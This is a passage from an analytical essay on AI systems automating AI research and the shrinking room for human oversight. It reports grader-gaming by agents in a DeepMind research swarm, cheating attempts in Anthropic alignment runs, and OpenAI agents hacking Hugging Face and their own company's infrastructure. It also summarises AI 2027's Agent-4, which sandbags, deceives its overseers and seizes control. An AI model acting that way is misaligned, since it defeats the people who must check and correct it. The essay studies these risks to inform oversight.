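Speeding up the work tenfold shortens the round to 28 days, but no speed-up can bring it below the 20 days that humans take to decide. Human approval therefore rules out singular growth, but it still allows growth that hardly any institution could keep up with. Twenty days is short for a parliament or a regulator, and Forethought expects that an intelligence explosion would by default leave no time for extended deliberation and slow trial and error.

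The gain of 1.5 per round is an assumption, and if the returns to research are low, later rounds will yield less. The size of the gain also depends on the scale used, so a 1,600-fold gain on some measure of capability does not make a system 1,600 times as clever. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

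An approval rule also needs to define a round, because a laboratory could otherwise comply while putting more into each one. If it packed ten of the old rounds into one, people would have to approve a single jump of about 58-fold, with no experience of the systems in between. If the rule covered only new pretraining runs, AI could go on improving its scaffold and fine-tuning its own weights between approvals. A workable rule would have to limit the size of each step as well as require approval, as some proposals for legal speed limits do.

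Someone would also have to measure how long each round of self-improvement takes. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it, in which a model practises tasks with checkable answers. Doubling times would not be a substitute, because if each round brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time can fall towards zero while the rounds stay the same length.

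### Amdahl's law and the pressure to drop review

The 20-day limit is an instance of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who published the argument behind it in 1967. If only part of a process gets faster, the rest limits the total gain:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of the original time that can get faster, and N is how many times faster it gets. In the example, p is 0.8, so the whole round gets about 3.6 times faster when N is 10, and no more than 5 times faster however large N is. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, organisations face the same limit, and human code review has already become a new bottleneck at the company.

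Amdahl's law also shows why people will want to cut the human review. If AI's part of a round takes 80 days, skipping the 20-day review lets a laboratory complete rounds 1.25 times as fast. If AI's part takes 8 days, the speedup is 3.5 times, and if it takes 0.8 days, 26 times. The review still takes 20 days, but as AI improves, a laboratory could make more and more progress in that time. A laboratory that keeps the review would fall behind a rival that skips it, and the gap would widen with each improvement.

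People might also need more than 20 days. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists rising validation costs as something that could hold back long-term growth, and cautions that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models why checking takes people so long. It treats a task as many small decisions. People have to specify what they want wherever AI cannot guess it, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work, and the effort for each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort until AI can handle all of it alone. In one simulation where AI correctly inferred 99% of what people wanted, human effort was about 94% lower than with AI that could infer nothing, and most of the remaining effort was checking.

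Liang admits that this proportionality is mostly built into the assumptions, and that it could fail if AI can learn during a task. In the model, one high-level choice can also settle many smaller ones, which greatly reduces the effort of specifying. Managers who make only the strategic choice of the next round's goal therefore need much less time than engineers who check everything in the round. But these managers then rely on someone else, possibly an AI, to tell them what the last round produced.

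Some evidence suggests that human approval can become a formality. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before it took many kinds of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests and that manual review can become habitual. The company has made automated checks the default on most of its plans. It found them at least as good as manual review on every measure it tested, and business customers who used them shipped about 25% more code changes. These are a vendor's figures about small operational decisions, most of them probably harmless. Still, when a reviewer approves almost everything and slows the work down, there is an obvious case for removing that reviewer, and the same could happen to a board that has approved 30 AI successors in a row.

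Anthropic also added a 24-hour review before Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, could work as an agent on the company's internal systems, according to the model's system card (a published safety report). Earlier models had started as soon as routine evaluations during training looked good enough. A team ran about a dozen checks in parallel, and research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block. The checks found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

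Anthropic gives several reasons for this. The 24-hour limit encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, many of the worst behaviours were rare, and the automated tester had trouble imitating very long tasks. More time would have helped with the first two problems, but perhaps not the third. In the terms of the worked example, the company lengthened the human part of its round from almost nothing to a day because its models had become more capable. Competitive pressure alone would have led it to do the opposite. A day was still too short to find the most important problems.

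### Experiments that intelligence cannot shorten

Experiments, as well as human decisions, slow each round of self-improvement. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that no amount of intelligence can eliminate the time experiments take. A cleverer researcher picks better hypotheses to test, but each test still takes the same amount of time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

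In Luuk's model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β (beta) and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of a productive pick is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

One agent's advantage over another is the ratio of these chances, which can never exceed the ratio of their β values. An agent with β = 0.9 is therefore at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however hard the problem is. Luuk simulated six kinds of search, and the faster of these two agents was at most 8.9 times as fast as the other. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose correctly needed about 95 times as long to finish.

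The simulations also required some steps to wait for authorisation. With fast digital tests, these delays cut the stronger agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. This follows from Amdahl's law, because an agent that wastes little time on dead ends spends a larger share of its time waiting for permission. Approval steps therefore slow the most capable systems by the largest proportion, so the owners of those systems gain most from removing the steps.

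The ceiling follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence. The agents cannot invent a quicker test or learn more from the same one, though good scientists do both. Luuk also acknowledges that the model leaves out competitive races and the reuse of earlier discoveries. The argument is strongest for chips, factories and medicine. It is weaker for the software loop, which is mostly digital, because Luuk concedes that trial and error can go much faster in purely digital work.

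Some delay would remain even without human review. Trammell points out that training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. If these steps took five days in each round, a laboratory that abolished human review would still need at least that long per round.

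Slow experiments may also make it easier to keep people involved. If a training run takes 20 days, managers can spend those days deliberating about the next round without delaying anything, at least on questions that don't depend on the result. Human decision time slows the process only when it lasts longer than the laboratory's other waits. In chip development, that leaves people months to deliberate. In a software loop with very short experiments, almost every hour of deliberation would be an hour of delay.

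### The simulated mathematics conference

Approval between rounds gives people no control over what happens during a round. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 AI agents worked on 71 mathematics problems in a kind of simulated research conference (summarised and quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read every successful submission in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating.

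The conference began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One of them then discovered that it could fool the automatic grader by redefining mathematical notation in a submission. The trick spread through the shared library and later through private messages. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems, from a set that included unsolved conjectures.

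Nine of the agents used the trick readily, and five more adopted it after some hesitation, because honest work could no longer compete. Another 24 refused and objected, while 62 never noticed it. The objectors warned their peers, filed bug reports and proposed repairs, and one stopped proving theorems in protest. But nobody was monitoring the feedback channel in real time, and the agents could not remove false proofs or penalise the cheats. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026), an industry analyst's essay, adds that people read the complaints only afterwards.

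This was an isolated experiment, but it shows that a daily review, which would be frequent by most companies' standards, can come far too late. Someone who read the first complaint within a few minutes might have saved much of the contest.

In a self-improvement loop, the damage could also affect the decision to use these agents for the next round. The people deciding would have seen a score of 71 out of 71. Without time to investigate the score, they would probably have approved the agents, even though the most useful evidence was in an unread inbox. One remedy would be to pause the work whenever an agent complains, until a person has looked at the complaint. This would give AI systems a limited power to stop the process and give people time to judge. But false alarms would also take time, and a laboratory in a race would have the same reason to drop the pauses as to drop the review.

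## Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI as AI takes over AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their AI research is now done by AI. They describe a similar division of work, in which people choose what to pursue and AI does a growing share of the rest. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic names research taste as an area where people are better for now.

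Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. A new employee gets a task someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. There is plenty of evidence that Claude can now do the first two kinds of work, but the evidence on the third is thinner and much harder to interpret.

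### Code and experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a count of lines ignores quality. Some of the extra code also goes into projects that nobody would otherwise have started. In an earlier study of Anthropic's staff, such projects made up 27% of the work they did with Claude. The fourfold gain that its researchers report comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people, and the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In an outside review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) objected to the sample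 size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Anthropic gives every new model a test that does not rely on self-reports. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how much the starting code can be improved, so nobody should expect real training runs to become 52 times as fast. People set both the task and the measure of success beforehand, so Claude has no say in the goal.

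Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that engineers gave it also rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. Another Claude judged the sessions. Once, when a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the single debugging setting that was causing the crashes. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

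People are also handing some of the checking to AI. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website.

### A research project with a human goal and a human score

In April 2026, Anthropic published a safety project in which Claude agents did nearly all the research. The project tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Anthropic measured success as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

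Two researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with each other. If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours, so the result does not show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. But the agents' computing cost roughly $22 an hour, so a company can afford many hours of their work.

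People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Those choices mattered a great deal, because the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents scored very well on the rubric, but it did not fully capture what the company wanted. The project was also unusually well suited to delegation, since few research questions have a single number that measures progress toward the answer.

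Agents may also try to manipulate the score itself. In a later study, Anthropic had Claude agents work on ten kinds of alignment failure, and a monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. The company rejected the agents' methods only if they damaged capabilities on a limited list it had chosen beforehand, so whoever writes that list decides which kinds of damage count.

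### The next-step experiment

In one experiment, Anthropic tried to measure judgment directly. The company took 129 moments from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a test. At each moment, the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session astray for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

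Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat it 64%. With only 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the models probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude now has better judgment than they do. Even at those moments, Mythos Preview failed to beat the researcher's choice about a third of the time. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and in those cases the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time.

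How the models would do across a whole session depends on how often researchers go wrong, which these figures don't reveal. Suppose, as a simplification, that every moment belongs to one of the two groups, that a share w of them are mistakes, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. Its suggestion would then be better in this share of cases:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

If researchers go wrong at 10% of moments, the model's idea is better about 24% of the time. For the model's idea to be better half the time, researchers would have to go wrong at about 68% of moments.

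The model's suggestions could still be very useful. A wrong turn might waste a day of a researcher's time, while a slightly inferior step might waste ten minutes. A researcher who asks for a second opinion and can recognise a good one gets the benefit of the 64% without suffering much from the 20%, whereas a laboratory that lets the model choose every step also bears the full harm from the 20%. The experiment therefore supports using AI as an adviser much more strongly than letting it decide.

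The judging also has weaknesses. The judge had the result of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody tried. This probably hurt the researchers at the 129 bad moments and helped them at the 127 good ones, so the true win rates may be closer together than 64% and 20%. The judge was also a Claude model. In the second test, which Anthropic ran partly to check for bias, the judge chose the researchers four times out of five. That rules out a judge that nearly always favours Claude, but not one with a milder bias.

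Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate. Anthropic answers that daily research is largely a series of such steps, and that AI mostly advances by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, an AI system that chose most of the steps would considerably influence where the research ended up, even if a person had chosen what to investigate.

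### From helping to leading in six months

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure its research as a whole in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development and at least collaborated in more than 90%. AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result, according to the definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

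Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures. According to the report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude rated the level of automation. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Part of the steep rise may come from the rating scale, since a modest improvement can move many similar tasks from collaborating to leading at about the same time.

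OpenAI's figures suggest a similar change. Before June, its agents worked fewer total hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday a person did. The company says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

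People still intervened at least once in more than half of the cases where OpenAI's agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning makes up only a minimal share of the agents' text. That fits OpenAI's account of who sets priorities, but it is weak evidence, because plans are much shorter than code and a one-sentence recommendation to drop a project can matter more than 10,000 lines of code.

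An outside assessment supports this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. According to Globaia's summary, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

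METR's estimate also bears on an earlier dispute about how much AI must help before progress doubles. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If METR is right about both the doubling and its main cause, Anthropic's estimate was probably much too high. People at the company would then have less time between models than it had expected.

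The next change might be that AI starts most of the work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described several steps of AI adoption and placed Anthropic on the third, "pushing toward" the fourth. At the fourth step, as Bodkin and colleagues quote him, Claude starts most of the agents, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". An AI system that decides which tasks are worth starting sets many of the priorities, even if people still formally set the direction.

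### How much of the work people can follow

People can approve a result without understanding it, and the volume of work makes understanding difficult. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, and managers now put more weight on judgment and autonomy when they hire.

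Most monitoring is automated. Some monitors check agents' actions beforehand, and in August they blocked about one in every 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Others review finished work and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Around 50 of those reach a human reviewer, so people see about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Those 50 may well be the ones that most need human review, but only if the monitors rank the transcripts well. 杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time in August.

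Bodkin and colleagues quote similar worries at OpenAI. The researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that staff were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research driven by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." These are individual impressions, but Bodkin and colleagues also point out that neither company has published measurements of how well staff understand the work or proposed a level of automation that would trigger limits.

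They suggest testing this with audits that resemble oral exams. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, and the people responsible would explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could. The auditors would not demand a full account of why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can give one. If a tenth of the work would fail an audit, a pilot of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure. The pilot would take auditors about 1,000 hours and laboratory staff about 150. Such audits could show whether people understand the work, but they might never examine the people who choose goals and budgets.

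*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because agents produce more work that needs checking, while people lose the hands-on knowledge they need to check it. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave far more detailed records than people do, a company can watch them continuously, and staff who no longer write code have more time to supervise. But a company may use the time it saves to make models more capable, which would create more to oversee.

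They propose more than a dozen measures, of which these bear most directly on who decides:

- how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions
- how researchers divide their time
- which actions AI systems have permission to take
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research process
- which defects got past reviewers, and how long they went unnoticed

Chan and colleagues think companies could start with the first three fairly easily. They want governments to set up confidential reporting of several measures, including the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. OpenAI's figure on planning is the closest either company has come to publishing a measure of AI use in high-stakes decisions, but it counts text rather than decisions.

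Someone also has to decide when a measurement should change what a company does. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The disagreement shows how much discretion a company has when it both sets a limit and judges whether it has reached it. METR's access gives outsiders some check on that judgment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for assessing the company's acceleration, saying it could help other AI developers.

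### Three futures and what researchers expected

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls, perhaps because judgment doesn't improve with more computing power and data, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. In another, AI development becomes largely automated and efficiency gains compound, but people still set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards this future.

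In the remaining future, AI systems build their own successors. People mostly oversee and verify the work of a growing laboratory that AI runs, and the pace depends on computing power or the discovery of more efficient algorithms. Anthropic is least sure what would happen to alignment in this future. Small faults might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Or the models might solve the problem themselves, or be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't. If they halted it, AI would have made perhaps the most important strategic decision.

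The future in which people keep setting direction looks like shared control, but Anthropic's own argument suggests that it might not last. The company thinks research taste may be "just another AI capability", which models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Licklider's partnership has the same weakness, since it lasts only while people are useful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. On that forecast, people might set direction for only a couple of years.

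Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, who mostly expected this order of events. Fifteen of them distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought the ideas would be harder to automate. Two said more specifically that AI can produce plenty of ideas, but that telling the good ones from the bad is hard. What happened over the following year fits that view fairly well.

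Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, and academics said that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. Both could be right, since the people who see the most evidence often also have the most at stake.

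Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. If companies do keep the models internal, governments and the public might not know there was a decision to share. The researchers disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that precise limits soon stop matching the danger they are meant to capture, while vague ones are hard to enforce. Almost all of the researchers favoured more transparency, which would help outsiders see who makes the decisions but would not give them power to change those decisions.

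### Piper's charge that losing control is the plan

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that even if nothing goes wrong, the companies' success will reduce human oversight. They want enormous numbers of AI agents to do their research, more than people can watch, so managers will depend on AI-written reports. Each new model the managers approve speeds up the work, so the next report arrives before they have finished the last one. Eventually, the current generation of models makes the key decisions about the next, because people can no longer follow the choices without its guidance. Piper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "As the systems become more capable, the results become harder to interpret."

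The figures on agents and transcripts support Piper's claim about attention, but her conclusion that oversight must "necessarily" shrink is less secure. If AI monitors catch problems that people would have missed, oversight in Chan and colleagues' sense could improve even as people spend fewer hours on it. This works only if people have good reason to trust the monitors and still understand enough to act on a warning. Piper's timing is also debatable, since she calls this the plan for "next spring" but quotes OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher.

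OpenAI's report answers part of the charge in Piper's article, though it appeared two days earlier. The company says it wants an automated researcher that works under human supervision, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It adds that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. These statements contradict the idea that either company intends to give up the largest decisions, but they don't explain how people will keep making those decisions well when AI supplies nearly all the information.

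OpenAI has stopped some of its own work at least once. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company found that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down its training system, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. People could still stop training, and the company could tolerate a two-week pause, but they acted only after the agents had done the damage.

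A later restriction had much less effect on the overall pace. On August 7, OpenAI confined a model called Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in these training workloads fell by another 59%. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models.

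## The AI 2027 scenario and its oversight committee

When OpenAI paused part of its training in July 2026, its managers knew what had gone wrong and could accept losing two weeks. In *AI 2027*, a scenario written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, people face a similar decision without knowing what has gone wrong or having time to spare (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, hands its research and many of its decisions over to AI. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started over many times before they had a version they found plausible.

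### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

AI 2027 measures the speed of research by how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI. With a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it otherwise would in three, even after counting the time experiments take. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and extra chips for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress about five times as fast.

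| System | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 | Manage it closely, like a scatterbrained employee |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Each direct a team of AI copies |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Give high-level feedback and supply research taste |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 | Barely follow the work |

Research taste is the last important thing people contribute. Agent-2 has about as much of it as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. By June 2027, when a researcher proposes an idea, the AIs often answer with a report showing that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. Research would still slow by half without the human staff, but the staff spend most of their time trying to keep up with the AIs' findings.

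Meanwhile, Agent-3 starts to advise on strategy, including how to allocate resources and how to handle the government. Managers are sceptical at first, but defer to it more as its short-term advice works out. That record is a poor guide to long-term decisions, where nobody can soon check the results and Agent-3 tends to tell people what they want to hear. Agent-3 gains a share in strategic decisions because people find its advice useful, without anyone at OpenBrain deciding to give it one.

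By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are working at about 50 times human speed. A shortage of chips for experiments limits the speedup in algorithmic progress to 50 times, but a board that met monthly would still have about four years' worth of progress to discuss at each meeting.

### The committee's position in October 2027

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks and the appearance of honesty, so it wants to push AI research forward and treats its other instructions as a nuisance. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself instead of the company. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if they had been underperforming on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4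 and go back to Agent-3. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government sets up an Oversight Committee that includes both officials and the company's leaders.

The committee can formally stop the project, but its members have little hope of understanding what they are voting on. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, and Agent-3 cannot understand Agent-4. Only about ten alignment researchers have access to the system. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity, so it guards the network where any misconduct of its own would occur.

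Refusing would be risky too, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Opponents of a pause argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed, with extra safety training and better monitoring. The committee's one real advantage is that it can still go back to Agent-3.

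### Two endings from one vote

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, two members vote the other way, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down and reassess.

If the committee carries on, the company applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which can identify the evidence that would make the committee slow down and ensures that none appears. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. In 2030, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Afterwards, to satisfy some of Agent-4's drives, bioengineered creatures resembling humans sit in something like offices, looking at readouts and approving of everything, much as the human authorities did in 2028.

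If the committee slows down, the company locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them telling contradictory lies, which persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down. The slowdown made it possible to get this proof, so a committee that required conclusive evidence before slowing down would probably never have seen any.

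Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English but has a multiplier of only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70, so OpenBrain loses its lead. To compensate, the President shuts down the projects of five American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The ending also assumes that a much larger research team produces an aligned system by January 2028, and that nobody on the committee uses AI to seize power in the meantime.

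Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and only four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending. By then, AI has written most of the tests and safety arguments that people rely on, and the human researchers can no longer keep up. People still make some of the largest choices, but when the President wants a strategy towards China, he chooses from three options that Safer-3 drew up, and picks the most aggressive.

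At the end of this branch, a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials, including the President, holds power. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. Every member can also read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for a member to plot with the AI's help. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, calls the result "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though he thinks the group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee eventually hands power to Congress or keeps it for good. The AI obeys the committee because its alignment training worked, but if the training had failed, the committee couldn't have known until it was too late.

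### Consensus-1

In both endings, America and China avoid war by having an AI enforce a treaty. Neither government trusts the other to keep a promise, so their AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, and hardware to run it. In the slowdown ending, the treaty overrides any later order to Consensus-1 or attempt to retrain it, and the new chips can run only Consensus-1. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, under international monitoring.

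Breaking the agreement gets harder as more of a country's infrastructure runs Consensus-1. A country that breaks it at 30% has to fight that 30% as well as everything its rival has. It could hide a few data centres, but Consensus-1 will search for them once it runs on most of the country's computers. The two governments can therefore bind themselves to the agreement without trusting each other.

Both countries have to trust the AI that enforces their treaty and whoever wrote its instructions. In the race ending, both countries' AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 serves them instead of the people who think they commissioned it. In the slowdown ending, China's DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray its own side, and it and America's Safer-4 divide the resources of space between them. Their deal resembles Good's half-joking summit, at which American and Russian machines decide to merge. The peace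 treaty hides the deal, and the same mechanism enforces both. Safer-4 tells the White House all this, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. In 2030, a coup that the AIs have planned for years topples the Chinese government.

Kokotajlo and colleagues think that nobody could build such an AI today, but that it will be easy once people know how to align superintelligence. This makes it dangerous, because it is safe only after people have solved alignment, and if they wrongly believe they have, they give up their chance to correct the mistake. The authors also consider a simpler agreement in which both countries switch off their AI chips and inspectors check that they stay off. This would be extremely costly, but it would be the easiest option to verify. A hidden data centre with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the old pace. People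 could also turn the chips back on.

### Modelled dates and invented events

The scenario's dates come from forecasting models. METR had found that the length of the coding tasks AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. "AI 2027" combined this trend with estimates of the gap between test tasks and real work, and concluded that 2027 was one of the most likely years for the arrival of an AI that could do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply.

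For each later milestone, AI 2027 estimates how long people would take to reach it without AI, then shortens that time to allow for AI's help. For example, if people needed four years and AI made the work ten times as fast, the step would take about five months. These steps lead from superhuman coding in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. AI 2027 considers it plausible that this progress could be up to five times faster or slower.

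The authors did not derive the whistleblower, the committee or the vote from a model. They think it is very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, and quite plausible that such a system would care about people to some extent. They compare predicting the strategy of an AI more capable than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

AI 2027 also assumes that from Agent-3 onwards, AI reasons in a form that people can't read. Its authors write that if the systems that automated AI research still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. The committee's ignorance therefore depends heavily on one technical guess. Even without that assumption, the committee would be short of time, and at 50 times the normal pace it would struggle to supervise even a well-meaning system.

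### Objections to the timing and the takeoff

AI 2027 depicts a faster timeline than most of its authors expected. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

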